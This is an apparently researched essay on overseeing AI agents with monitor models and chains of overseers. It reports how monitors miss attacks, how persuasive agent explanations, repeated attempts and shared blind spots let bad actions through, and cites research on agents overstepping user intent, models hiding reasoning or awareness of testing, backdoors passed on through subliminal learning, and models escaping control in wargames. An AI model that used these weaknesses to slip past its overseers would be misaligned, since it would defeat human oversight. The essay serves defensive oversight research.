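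In a test with 926 messages, the software accepted 10 of 712 lies. All 10 cited real events that no longer reflected the current state, such as software tests that passed before someone changed the code. On its own, A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712. Ghosh designed both the evidence scheme and the benchmark. The scheme also depends on trusting the service that keeps the log.

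For the expense claim, a log could prove that the office agent opened the receipt on the document-sharing site, but not that the receipt was genuine. The useful log entry would be one showing a lookup in the railway's records.

Macaroons support this kind of check because a condition can require fresh proof from another service. The token for claim 27 could be valid only together with a confirmation from a program that has just found the booking. The payment program would then check both the agent's authority and the facts of the claim before it released the money.

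The agents could use the same information. After the gate refused 257 requests in Zhu and colleagues' study, the researchers showed the models the true state of the record, and the models chose a safe step in all 257 cases. They were tested on only a single extra turn, and responding after a refusal is easier than spotting a false claim unaided. Still, the result suggests that even models that rely too readily on approvals can respond sensibly when shown the facts.

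The company has to look up the booking just before it pays, because the employee could buy a real ticket, submit his claim and then return the ticket for a refund. If he waits to return it until the company has paid him, no check before payment can catch the refund. The company would have to look up the booking again after the travel date and recover the money from his next salary.

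## Monitor models and what their approval covers

The railway can check its records to see whether an employee bought a ticket, but most of what agents do can't be checked this way. For example, no record lists which files an agent may safely delete or which customer deserves a refund. Companies leave many of these judgements to monitor models. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), monitors are now the main way AI developers oversee the agents they use internally, and developers often build these monitors from their own internal models.

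In the expense claim, the monitor read "Approved train ticket, pay 100 dollars" and let the payment through. The company takes this approval to mean that the payment is safe, but none of its reasons for trusting the monitor are about this payment.

| Why the company trusts the monitor | What this supports | How a bad payment can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer doesn't expect it to work against its users | It won't knowingly approve a fraud | The forged receipt misleads it |
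| It did well on tests | It catches most bad actions like those in the tests | The fraud is unlike anything in the tests |
| It comes from the same developer as the agent | The company has already vetted the developer | It makes the same mistake as the agent |

monika_j and Hobbhahn also treat a monitor's trustworthiness and its ability to detect misbehaviour as separate claims. A third claim is that monitors cover every place where agents work, since a good monitor is no help where nobody has installed it.

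Test scores, the most tempting of these reasons because they are numbers, reflect only the methods that the testers tried, and agents and attackers can mislead monitors in many ways. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

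### How many approved actions are bad

Suppose that a share b of an agent's actions are bad. The monitor misses a share m of the bad ones and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. Then:

share of approved actions that are bad = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

If 1% of an agent's actions are bad, and the monitor misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, about 0.11% of the actions it approves are bad. The table shows what happens to 10,000 actions if the agent's wording influences the monitor so strongly that it misses 80% of the bad ones.

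| | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions approved | 10 | 80 |
| Good actions approved | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Share of approved actions that are bad | 0.11% | 0.84% |
| Actions flagged | 585 | 515 |

Without a monitor the share would be 1%, so at a miss rate of 80% the monitor's approval provides almost no information. The company might not notice, because most flags were already false alarms and the total number of flags falls by only 12%.

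The 0.11% is also an average over everything the agent does, so it is a poor guide to the risk from a dishonest employee, whose claims may all be false. Each false claim gets past the monitor 10% of the time, or 80% if the employee has learned what kind of claim the office agent will describe favourably.

### The monitor reads what the agent wrote

A monitor can judge only what it receives, and much of that comes from the agent it is judging. The word "approved" in the office agent's proposal comes from the employee's email, so the email can influence the monitor even though the monitor never reads it.

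Claude Code restricts this influence by limiting what its monitor sees. It used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, which became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, a monitor approves or blocks them instead. The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A program removes everything else, including the agent's own explanations and its tools' results.

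Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they can be persuasive but wrong, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved something earlier. It removes tool results because planted text usually arrives in them. If a file contains instructions to send the user's passwords to a website, the monitor can flag the resulting command without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent.

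In Anthropic's tests of other inputs, adding the explanations and tool results made the monitor miss more cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The monitor had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* finds more generally that monitors with less information often outperform those that see all of an agent's reasoning and tool calls.

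The monitor works in two stages. A quick filter classifies each action as allowed or blocked, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Good actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
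|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 1% of actions were bad and the monitor missed them as often as it missed the real oversteps, the second stage would reduce the number of good actions blocked from about 840 to 40 per 10,000 actions. It would also raise the share of approved actions that were bad from 0.07% to 0.17%. That is probably a good trade for a programmer but not for a bank. The miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

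In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but accepted an approval that didn't cover it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Removing the agent's explanations can't prevent this mistake, because the approval that the monitor misreads comes from the user's own messages. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

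Delegation can make an approval look broader than it is. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task appears to have the user's authority. Anthropic therefore runs the monitor when the orchestrator hands over the task, while the monitor can still compare the task with what the user said. The monitor also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, in case planted text took control of the sub-agent. If this review finds a problem, the orchestrator still gets the results, with a warning attached.

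### Giving the monitor independent facts

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to this restriction. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. In the expense claim example, a monitor with this restriction would receive the company's standing instruction to pay valid claims and a call that sends 100 dollars to an account. The word "approved" couldn't influence its decision, but the monitor also wouldn't have the evidence for the claim.

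A better design withholds the agent's account from the monitor and has ordinary software supply the facts. Anthropic moved toward this design after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. The monitor's input now includes whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved monitor caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

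For the expense claim, a program could give the monitor the result of the railway lookup. The monitor would then have evidence for rejecting a well-worded proposal to reimburse a ticket that nobody bought.

Auto mode also did well against prompt injection, although the monitor contributed little. The testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no monitor, so the models resisted nearly all of them by themselves.

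### Shared blind spots

Restricting the monitor's input doesn't help if the monitor would make the same mistake as the agent anyway. When Anthropic described auto mode, the monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is related to the models it was judging. If the agent and monitor have both wrongly learned from similar data that a command is harmless, the agent will try to run it and the monitor will approve it, even if neither influences the other. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk in general terms and calls for more varied sources of oversight, but offers no measurements.

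Shared errors also limit what a company gains from a second monitor. Suppose that two monitors each miss a share m of bad actions, that their misses have correlation ρ, and that an action needs approval from both. Then:

share of bad actions that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions and their errors are independent, 1% of bad actions get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. The second monitor then misses 55% of the bad actions that got past the first, although it misses only 10% of bad actions overall. In the earlier example, adding an independent monitor would reduce the share of approved actions that are bad from 0.11% to about 0.01%, while adding the correlated one would reduce it only to about 0.06%.

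To find out how similar models' errors really are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

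*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a simple example that applies the same formula to two graders. Of 100 items, both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on the other 10. They agree on 90% of items, but because each passes 90%, they would agree on 82% by chance. The similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

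Nine models then judged the answers of 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model from Meta correct on 67%. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

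Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, a monitor from another developer will give less protection as models improve and their work becomes harder for people to check.

The results cover only models from 2024 or earlier. The study measured similarity using multiple-choice exams, but getting a physics question wrong is a different kind of mistake from missing a dangerous command. It also can't show that similarity causes the favourable scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

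### Judges that favour their own students

Models can also become similar because one learns from another's output. Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one, which may later judge the trained model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this biases the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the small ones against each other, two at a time, on two standard sets of questions.

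To measure the bias, Li and colleagues compared how often each judge picked its own student as the winner with how often the two judges picked that student on average. If GPT-4o gave its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above that average. The final score is the average of this excess for the two students. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with another.

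The bias remained, though usually weaker, when the judge was only a relative of the teacher.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average bias |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer and same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias when paired with each other (−0.1% and 1.7%). But the score only detects differences between judges, so it would be near zero whether both judged fairly or both favoured the same style. Two monitors can likewise agree perfectly and share a fault. Jarmak gives the extreme case of two graders that pass everything and therefore agree 100% of the time.

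The judges usually couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a monitor whether it recognises a related model's work won't reveal whether it is biased. A small program trained to identify the student succeeded 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students' answers had recognisable traits from their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This is another reason to withhold an agent's explanations from its monitor, since tool calls have much less style than prose.

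In a separate test against human judgements, measuring the judge's bias on a different set of examples and correcting for it reduced the excess of errors in the students' favour from 17.8 to 7.3 points, while changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

Li and colleagues studied which answers judges prefer and did not test monitors that approve actions. They found the least bias on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. A monitor that checks whether a payment exceeds 500 dollars should therefore show little bias, while one that decides whether a payment "makes sense" may show more.

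### Monitors of different origin

The obvious remedy is to choose monitors from different developers. In July 2026, Apollo Research tested 16 models on recordings of coding agents' work, according to its *From Research to Product*. For the best coverage, its *All Monitoring Papers* recommends combining Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 89 cents per recording. A cheap pair from Google and OpenAI costs 4.4 cents.

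The prices don't account for false alarms. If two independent monitors each wrongly flag 5% of good actions and either can block, they will flag 9.75% between them. Goel and colleagues' comparison also shows that models from different developers can make the same mistakes. A company should therefore measure how often its monitors fail together, rather than assume they fail independently because they come from different suppliers.

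None of these combinations would stop the expense fraud if every monitor received the same proposal from the office agent, because they would all have the same false information.

### Fixed rules before the monitor

In auto mode, a fixed list lets the agent read and search files without consulting the monitor, because these actions change nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project without consulting it, because the user can review and reverse the changes. The monitor checks all other actions, including commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

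The user's own approval rules are also applied before the monitor checks a command. Many users have approved every command that starts a particular programming language, such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything, so these users have also approved programs that nobody has seen yet. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the monitor.

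Rules can also prohibit actions outright. Under Anthropic's rules, the monitor should never approve sending code or secrets outside the user's environment, even at the user's request. Users who still want to do this have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode. But the rule depends on the monitor, which is a model, to classify the command correctly. A gate that checks the destination against a list doesn't need that judgement, so it is better wherever someone can write the rule down.

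### Planted test cases

A company needs its monitor's miss rate to use the formula for approved actions, but ordinary use doesn't reveal that rate because bad actions are rare and nobody investigates most approved ones. In another of Jarmak's examples, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defective items, so overlooking one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

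The company can instead plant bad actions itself. Apollo Research recommends tasks in which the testers know for certain whether the failure is present. For the expense system, staff could submit forged claims, record the monitor's verdicts, and have the gate stop the payments whatever the verdict. If the monitor caught all 300 of 300 forged claims, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of claims of that kind.

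Testers can measure both leaks with the same cases. To measure influence, they can show the monitor each bad payment twice, once as a bare tool call and once with the office agent's description, and compare the miss rates. To measure shared errors, they can give the cases to two monitors and count how many both miss.

The words "of that kind" matter a great deal, as the range from 0.2% to 23% shows. UK AISI describes demonstrating that artificial attacks resemble the harmful behaviour a monitor will meet in use as an unsolved problem. The company should therefore add every real fraud it finds to its tests and be suspicious of a very low miss rate on cases its own staff invented.

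### When to ask a person

People are poor monitors when they have to approve everything. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

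The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97% of such requests, which suggests they aren't reading closely either.

Having people check everything alongside the monitor would have added very little. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%. Their average was 13.6%, so the commands that got past the monitor were also harder than usual for people to notice.

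People do better with fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Not every rejection prevents harm, but users are at least reading the plans. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a similar division of labour at AI companies, where monitors review records of agents' work and people examine only what the monitors flag.

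This arrangement is good at correcting false alarms but doesn't catch misses. In the example with 10,000 actions, people would review the 585 that the monitor flagged and none of the 10 bad ones that it approved. Random checks wouldn't help much, since a sample of 200 approved actions would include any of the 10 only about a fifth of the time. A better approach is to send actions to a person based on how much harm they could do, whether or not the monitor approved them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

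Auto mode also hands control to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, the agent receives the reason for each refusal and can look for a safer way. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it also gives an agent several chances to get a bad action approved. If the monitor independently missed 10% of bad attempts, at least one of three would succeed 27% of the time. The company could lower this risk by sending any second attempt at a blocked payment straight to a person.

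### Monitors that read internal activity

Some monitors examine the numbers that the model computes internally as it works, rather than the agent's words. Interest in them is growing because the older methods are becoming less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads the written reasoning then has less information to use.

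*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to make a model's internal activity readable. One model turns a snapshot of the activity into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the snapshot from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the information in the snapshot. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

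This reduces the agent's chance to persuade the monitor, but it doesn't reduce the problem of shared ancestry, because both models start as copies of the one they examine. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a description might leave out something important or get it wrong.

Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity. Until tests show how reliable these monitors are, a company should use them only as an additional check. They may make different errors from a monitor that reads actions.

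Even a perfect monitor of an office agent's internal activity would miss expense fraud that had fooled the agent. The monitor could expose an agent that knew a receipt was forged and paid anyway. But if the agent believed the receipt was real, its internal activity would show only that it thought it was paying a genuine claim.

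## Chains of overseers, each approved by the one before

A monitor is itself a model, so somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to use. People can do this as long as they understand the work better than the model does. Suppose the company's finance staff test a first checking model on claims they can judge themselves, and approve it. Later the company wants a stronger model to check contracts that nobody on the staff has the time or skill to assess. The staff could use nested oversight, in which the first model helps them evaluate the stronger one, and the stronger one then helps them evaluate its own successor.

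The idea resembles proof by induction, which establishes a statement for the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. If people can trust the first model, and every trusted model can reliably vet a slightly stronger one, people should eventually be able to trust models far too advanced for them to judge. Unlike a step in a proof, however, each approval in nested oversight is a judgement that may be wrong, and people are least able to check the last model, which can do the most harm.

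### What each link passes on

Researchers proposed several versions of this idea between 2018 and 2023. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the results. The next model learns from the combined answers and can then help with harder questions.

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, a model learns to predict which outputs people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward for training another model. The second model can then help people judge harder work and train a better reward model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both methods as splitting hard evaluations into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

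In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues tested in 2023, a stronger model learns from labels, such as "valid claim" or "invalid claim", supplied by a weaker model. Researchers hope the stronger model will learn what the labels are meant to capture without copying the weaker model's mistakes. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports that models trained this way have often outperformed the weaker models that taught them, but not models trained on correct labels.

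Answers, rewards and labels don't record what the overseer looked at. If the first checking model labels a forged claim as valid without anyone consulting the railway, the next model learns that such claims are valid, and the label doesn't show that the check was skipped.

### The odds over several steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, then:

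chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in one game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measured using Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They assume the game rating stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. The line can be steeper for Guards than for Houdinis, or the reverse.

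To oversee a much stronger model, the researchers divide the gap in general ability into n equal steps. At each step, a Guard faces a slightly stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games that a Guard can lose.

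When general ability helps both sides equally, the chance of success depends on the Guard's advantage a, which is its lead in game rating over a Houdini of the same general ability. For a gap of 400 points, the formula becomes:

chance that the chain holds = (1 + 10^((400/n − a)/400))^(−n)

| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 points | Advantage of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
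| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 47.9% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% | 88.2% |

Intermediate overseers therefore help only if the Guard has the advantage. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage. As the Guard's advantage grows, the best number of steps for this gap approaches 2.3, so even a very strong Guard gains nothing from a long chain here.

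They then measured ratings in four games and calculated the chain's chance of success, using the best number of steps for each.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two opposing models is right | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret Mafia member among six players | Helps both sides, the Guards more | 13.5% |
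| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a model has hidden a fault in a program | Helps the Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a model from escaping a fictional AI company | Helps the Guard but hardly the Houdini | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

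These figures are extrapolations, because the researchers ran only single games, never a chain. Their strongest and weakest models differed by only 274 points in general rating, so no pair had a gap of 400. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers instructed them to. I would not use the percentages as forecasts. The finding that the design of the game matters so much is more useful, because a developer can look for forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the model it oversees, as in Debate.

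### When the steps depend on one another

Suppose each of five steps succeeds 95% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of 0.95^5, or about 77%, that the whole chain holds. For the chain to hold 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

This calculation treats the steps as independent. The exact probability that the whole chain succeeds is the chance that the first step succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Tests of single steps don't measure these conditional chances. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either compound or shrink.

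A flaw in the first overseer can survive every later approval. Suppose that 10% of candidate first models are too lenient towards neat-looking receipts, and that the staff who test them notice this half the time and never reject a sound model. Out of 100 candidates, they approve 90 sound models and five lenient ones, so 5.3% of the approved models are lenient. Suppose also that a lenient model passes its standards on to its successor and then approves it. After four more approvals, the chance that the last model is lenient is still 5.3%.

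If nothing else can go wrong, this chain holds about 95% of the time, which is far better than 77%. But the four later approvals provide no evidence about the flaw. Five independent inspections of one model, each with the same chance of noticing the flaw, would have reduced the risk to about 0.35%. Counting five approvals as five inspections is the same mistake Alice makes when she counts Dan's experience twice.

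Dependence can also make a chain less reliable than the simple product suggests. If each overseer is a little more lenient than the one before, the success rates of five steps might be 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%. The chain would then hold only 44% of the time, while someone who tested only the first step and assumed the others matched it would estimate 77%.

### Corrections that hide weak work

Even an honest record of good results can mislead the people who decide which model to promote. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses the term "masking" for cases in which a reviewer's corrections hide how badly the agent below is working. If the agent gets a share r of its work right and the reviewer fixes a share c of the errors, then:

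quality after correction = r + (1 − r)c

Suppose the office agent handles 80% of claims correctly and the checking agent fixes 85% of its mistakes. The company sees 97% of claims handled correctly. If the office agent's accuracy drops to 60%, it makes twice as many mistakes, but the company still sees 94% of claims handled correctly. If the company then puts the office agent in charge of other agents because its record looks excellent, it gets an overseer that is wrong 40% of the time.

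In Azevedo's simulations, masking grew along a chain in which each layer worked on the previous layer's corrected output. Quality after correction was 1.77 times the agent's own quality at the first layer and 2.20 times at the fifth. A policy based only on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

The simulations also included two branches that drew on one source and later merged. Average quality hardly changed, but quality where they merged fell by 29% when the shared source failed. Two overseers that learned from the same predecessor could have this weakness, and their average scores wouldn't show it.

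Azevedo's simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, including reviewers who always catch a fixed share of errors and agents that never adapt to them, so it can't show how common masking is in practice. But the basic arithmetic and the suggested repair don't depend on the simulator. The repair is to record results both before and after correction, and to grant authority based on the results before correction.

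The repair fails when the checking agent misjudges a claim. If the agent misses a forged receipt, for example, both records list the claim as correct.

### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also pass on a defect through training data in which nobody can see it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which a teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of numbers. A filter removes everything except properly formatted numbers. A student model trained on what is left sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

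In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a trait survives in a chain of models. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had each produce number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had it produce its own, and repeated the process for ten generations. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model didn't mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

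The tenth generation stopped mentioning owls when the researchers removed the standard instructions used in its training, but its internal activity still leaned towards the owl preference on every question. A tester who used different instructions would therefore have missed the preference, which could have returned once the model was in use. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because those teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical.

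Every generation in this experiment was a copy of the same model, whereas in nested oversight each model is stronger than the last and often has a different design. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that number data didn't carry preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which adds a small set of new ones. The effect also depended on context. In one test, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training.

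Other results make the risk harder to dismiss. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), students were trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. A biased teacher influenced which pairs they saw, and this made students of different designs more sycophantic or misaligned. Recursive reward modelling relies on such preferences, so it may be more exposed than the experiments with numbers suggest. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that subliminal learning can also transfer an ability, a backdoor and a tendency to hack, although the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

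Reading the data more carefully won't necessarily help. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), a teacher's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text passed on the teacher's preferences. The effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference as when it was unrelated (18.1 and 19.1 percentage points for dolphins). The paper suggests keeping track of which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new training tasks and presents a method that detects and blocks the transfer without harming task performance.

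Staff can keep track of a chain of overseers by recording which model produced each training set. If they later find a flaw in the second model, they can identify every successor trained on its data, but the record doesn't help with flaws nobody has discovered.

### The person at the end of the chain

Someone still has to accept or reject the last model's work, and that person knows the model has a good reputation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge a model they believe is usually right, but their experiments involved a single model with no chain of overseers behind it.

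In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and it answered three of the four questions correctly. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after discussing the questions with the model. They would have got 75% by accepting all its answers.

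Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the discussion. This made no significant difference overall, but it improved their accuracy when the model was wrong.

The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check. That group got 73% right and the other 74%, while GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

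Both studies used models that are now very old and people without expertise in the subjects, so a specialist might do better. But every proposal for nested oversight should include the comparison with blind acceptance. If a judge is no more accurate than someone who accepts everything, the judge's approval adds very little to the model's own record. Knowing that four earlier overseers approved the model could easily make this problem worse, although neither study tested that.

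An easy precaution is to have the judge record an opinion before seeing the earlier verdicts. Recchia and colleagues mention a similar proposal from earlier research, to delay showing people the system's prediction. The precaution helps only if the judge can form an opinion without the model.

### Debates that end in one small check

A judge who can check the decisive point directly doesn't have to depend on a chain of approvals. In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a long change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. After several exchanges, the dispute comes down to which version of a software library the company is running. The judge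 can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Some evidence suggests that opposition helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single model that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When human experts took the model's role, many of the judges' errors arose because the expert obscured the relevant evidence.

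A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in experiments with people as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address it by giving the two models different jobs:

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims.
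2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

The estimator no longer has to find a mistake it suspects. It can assign low probabilities, and the prover then has to show that a particular probability is wrong. A prover that has hidden the mistake so well that neither side can find it will struggle to show this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.

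An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one in which slight changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the probability of the conclusion much. Suppose an argument depends on all of its 100 independent steps. If the estimator lowers each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. The design rejects such arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. The first version of the proof defined stability wrongly, and three of the paper's authors have since found and corrected the error.

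The design therefore fails safely on some questions, but it can't answer them. It also needs two models that oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Finally, the judge must be able to check the last small claim. A debate about the train ticket will expose the forgery if it ends at the railway's records, but may not if it ends at the receipt.

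### Questioning a model that cannot remember

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need an honest debater. Whoever runs a model can save its state and return to it later, so the overseer can ask about one part of the model's work, restore the saved state, and ask about another part. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because the restored state contains no record of that question.

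The overseer then checks a random sample of the judgements that the work relies on. This is enough only if the result is robust: a small share of wrong judgements couldn't change it. For example, if a false result requires more than 10% of the judgements to be wrong, 30 random checks will miss all the wrong ones at most about 4% of the time. In one experiment, the largest computation relied on about 67 million judgements by an image classifier. The overseer needed a median of about 76 checks across computations of all sizes.

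The guarantee fails if the model can leave notes for itself somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset. An agent with email or a shared folder could do this, so the method suits a model in an isolated environment better than an office agent. The guarantee also doesn't apply to results that depend on a single fact. One forged receipt among many correct items is enough to change whether the company owes the money.

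### Known answers at every link

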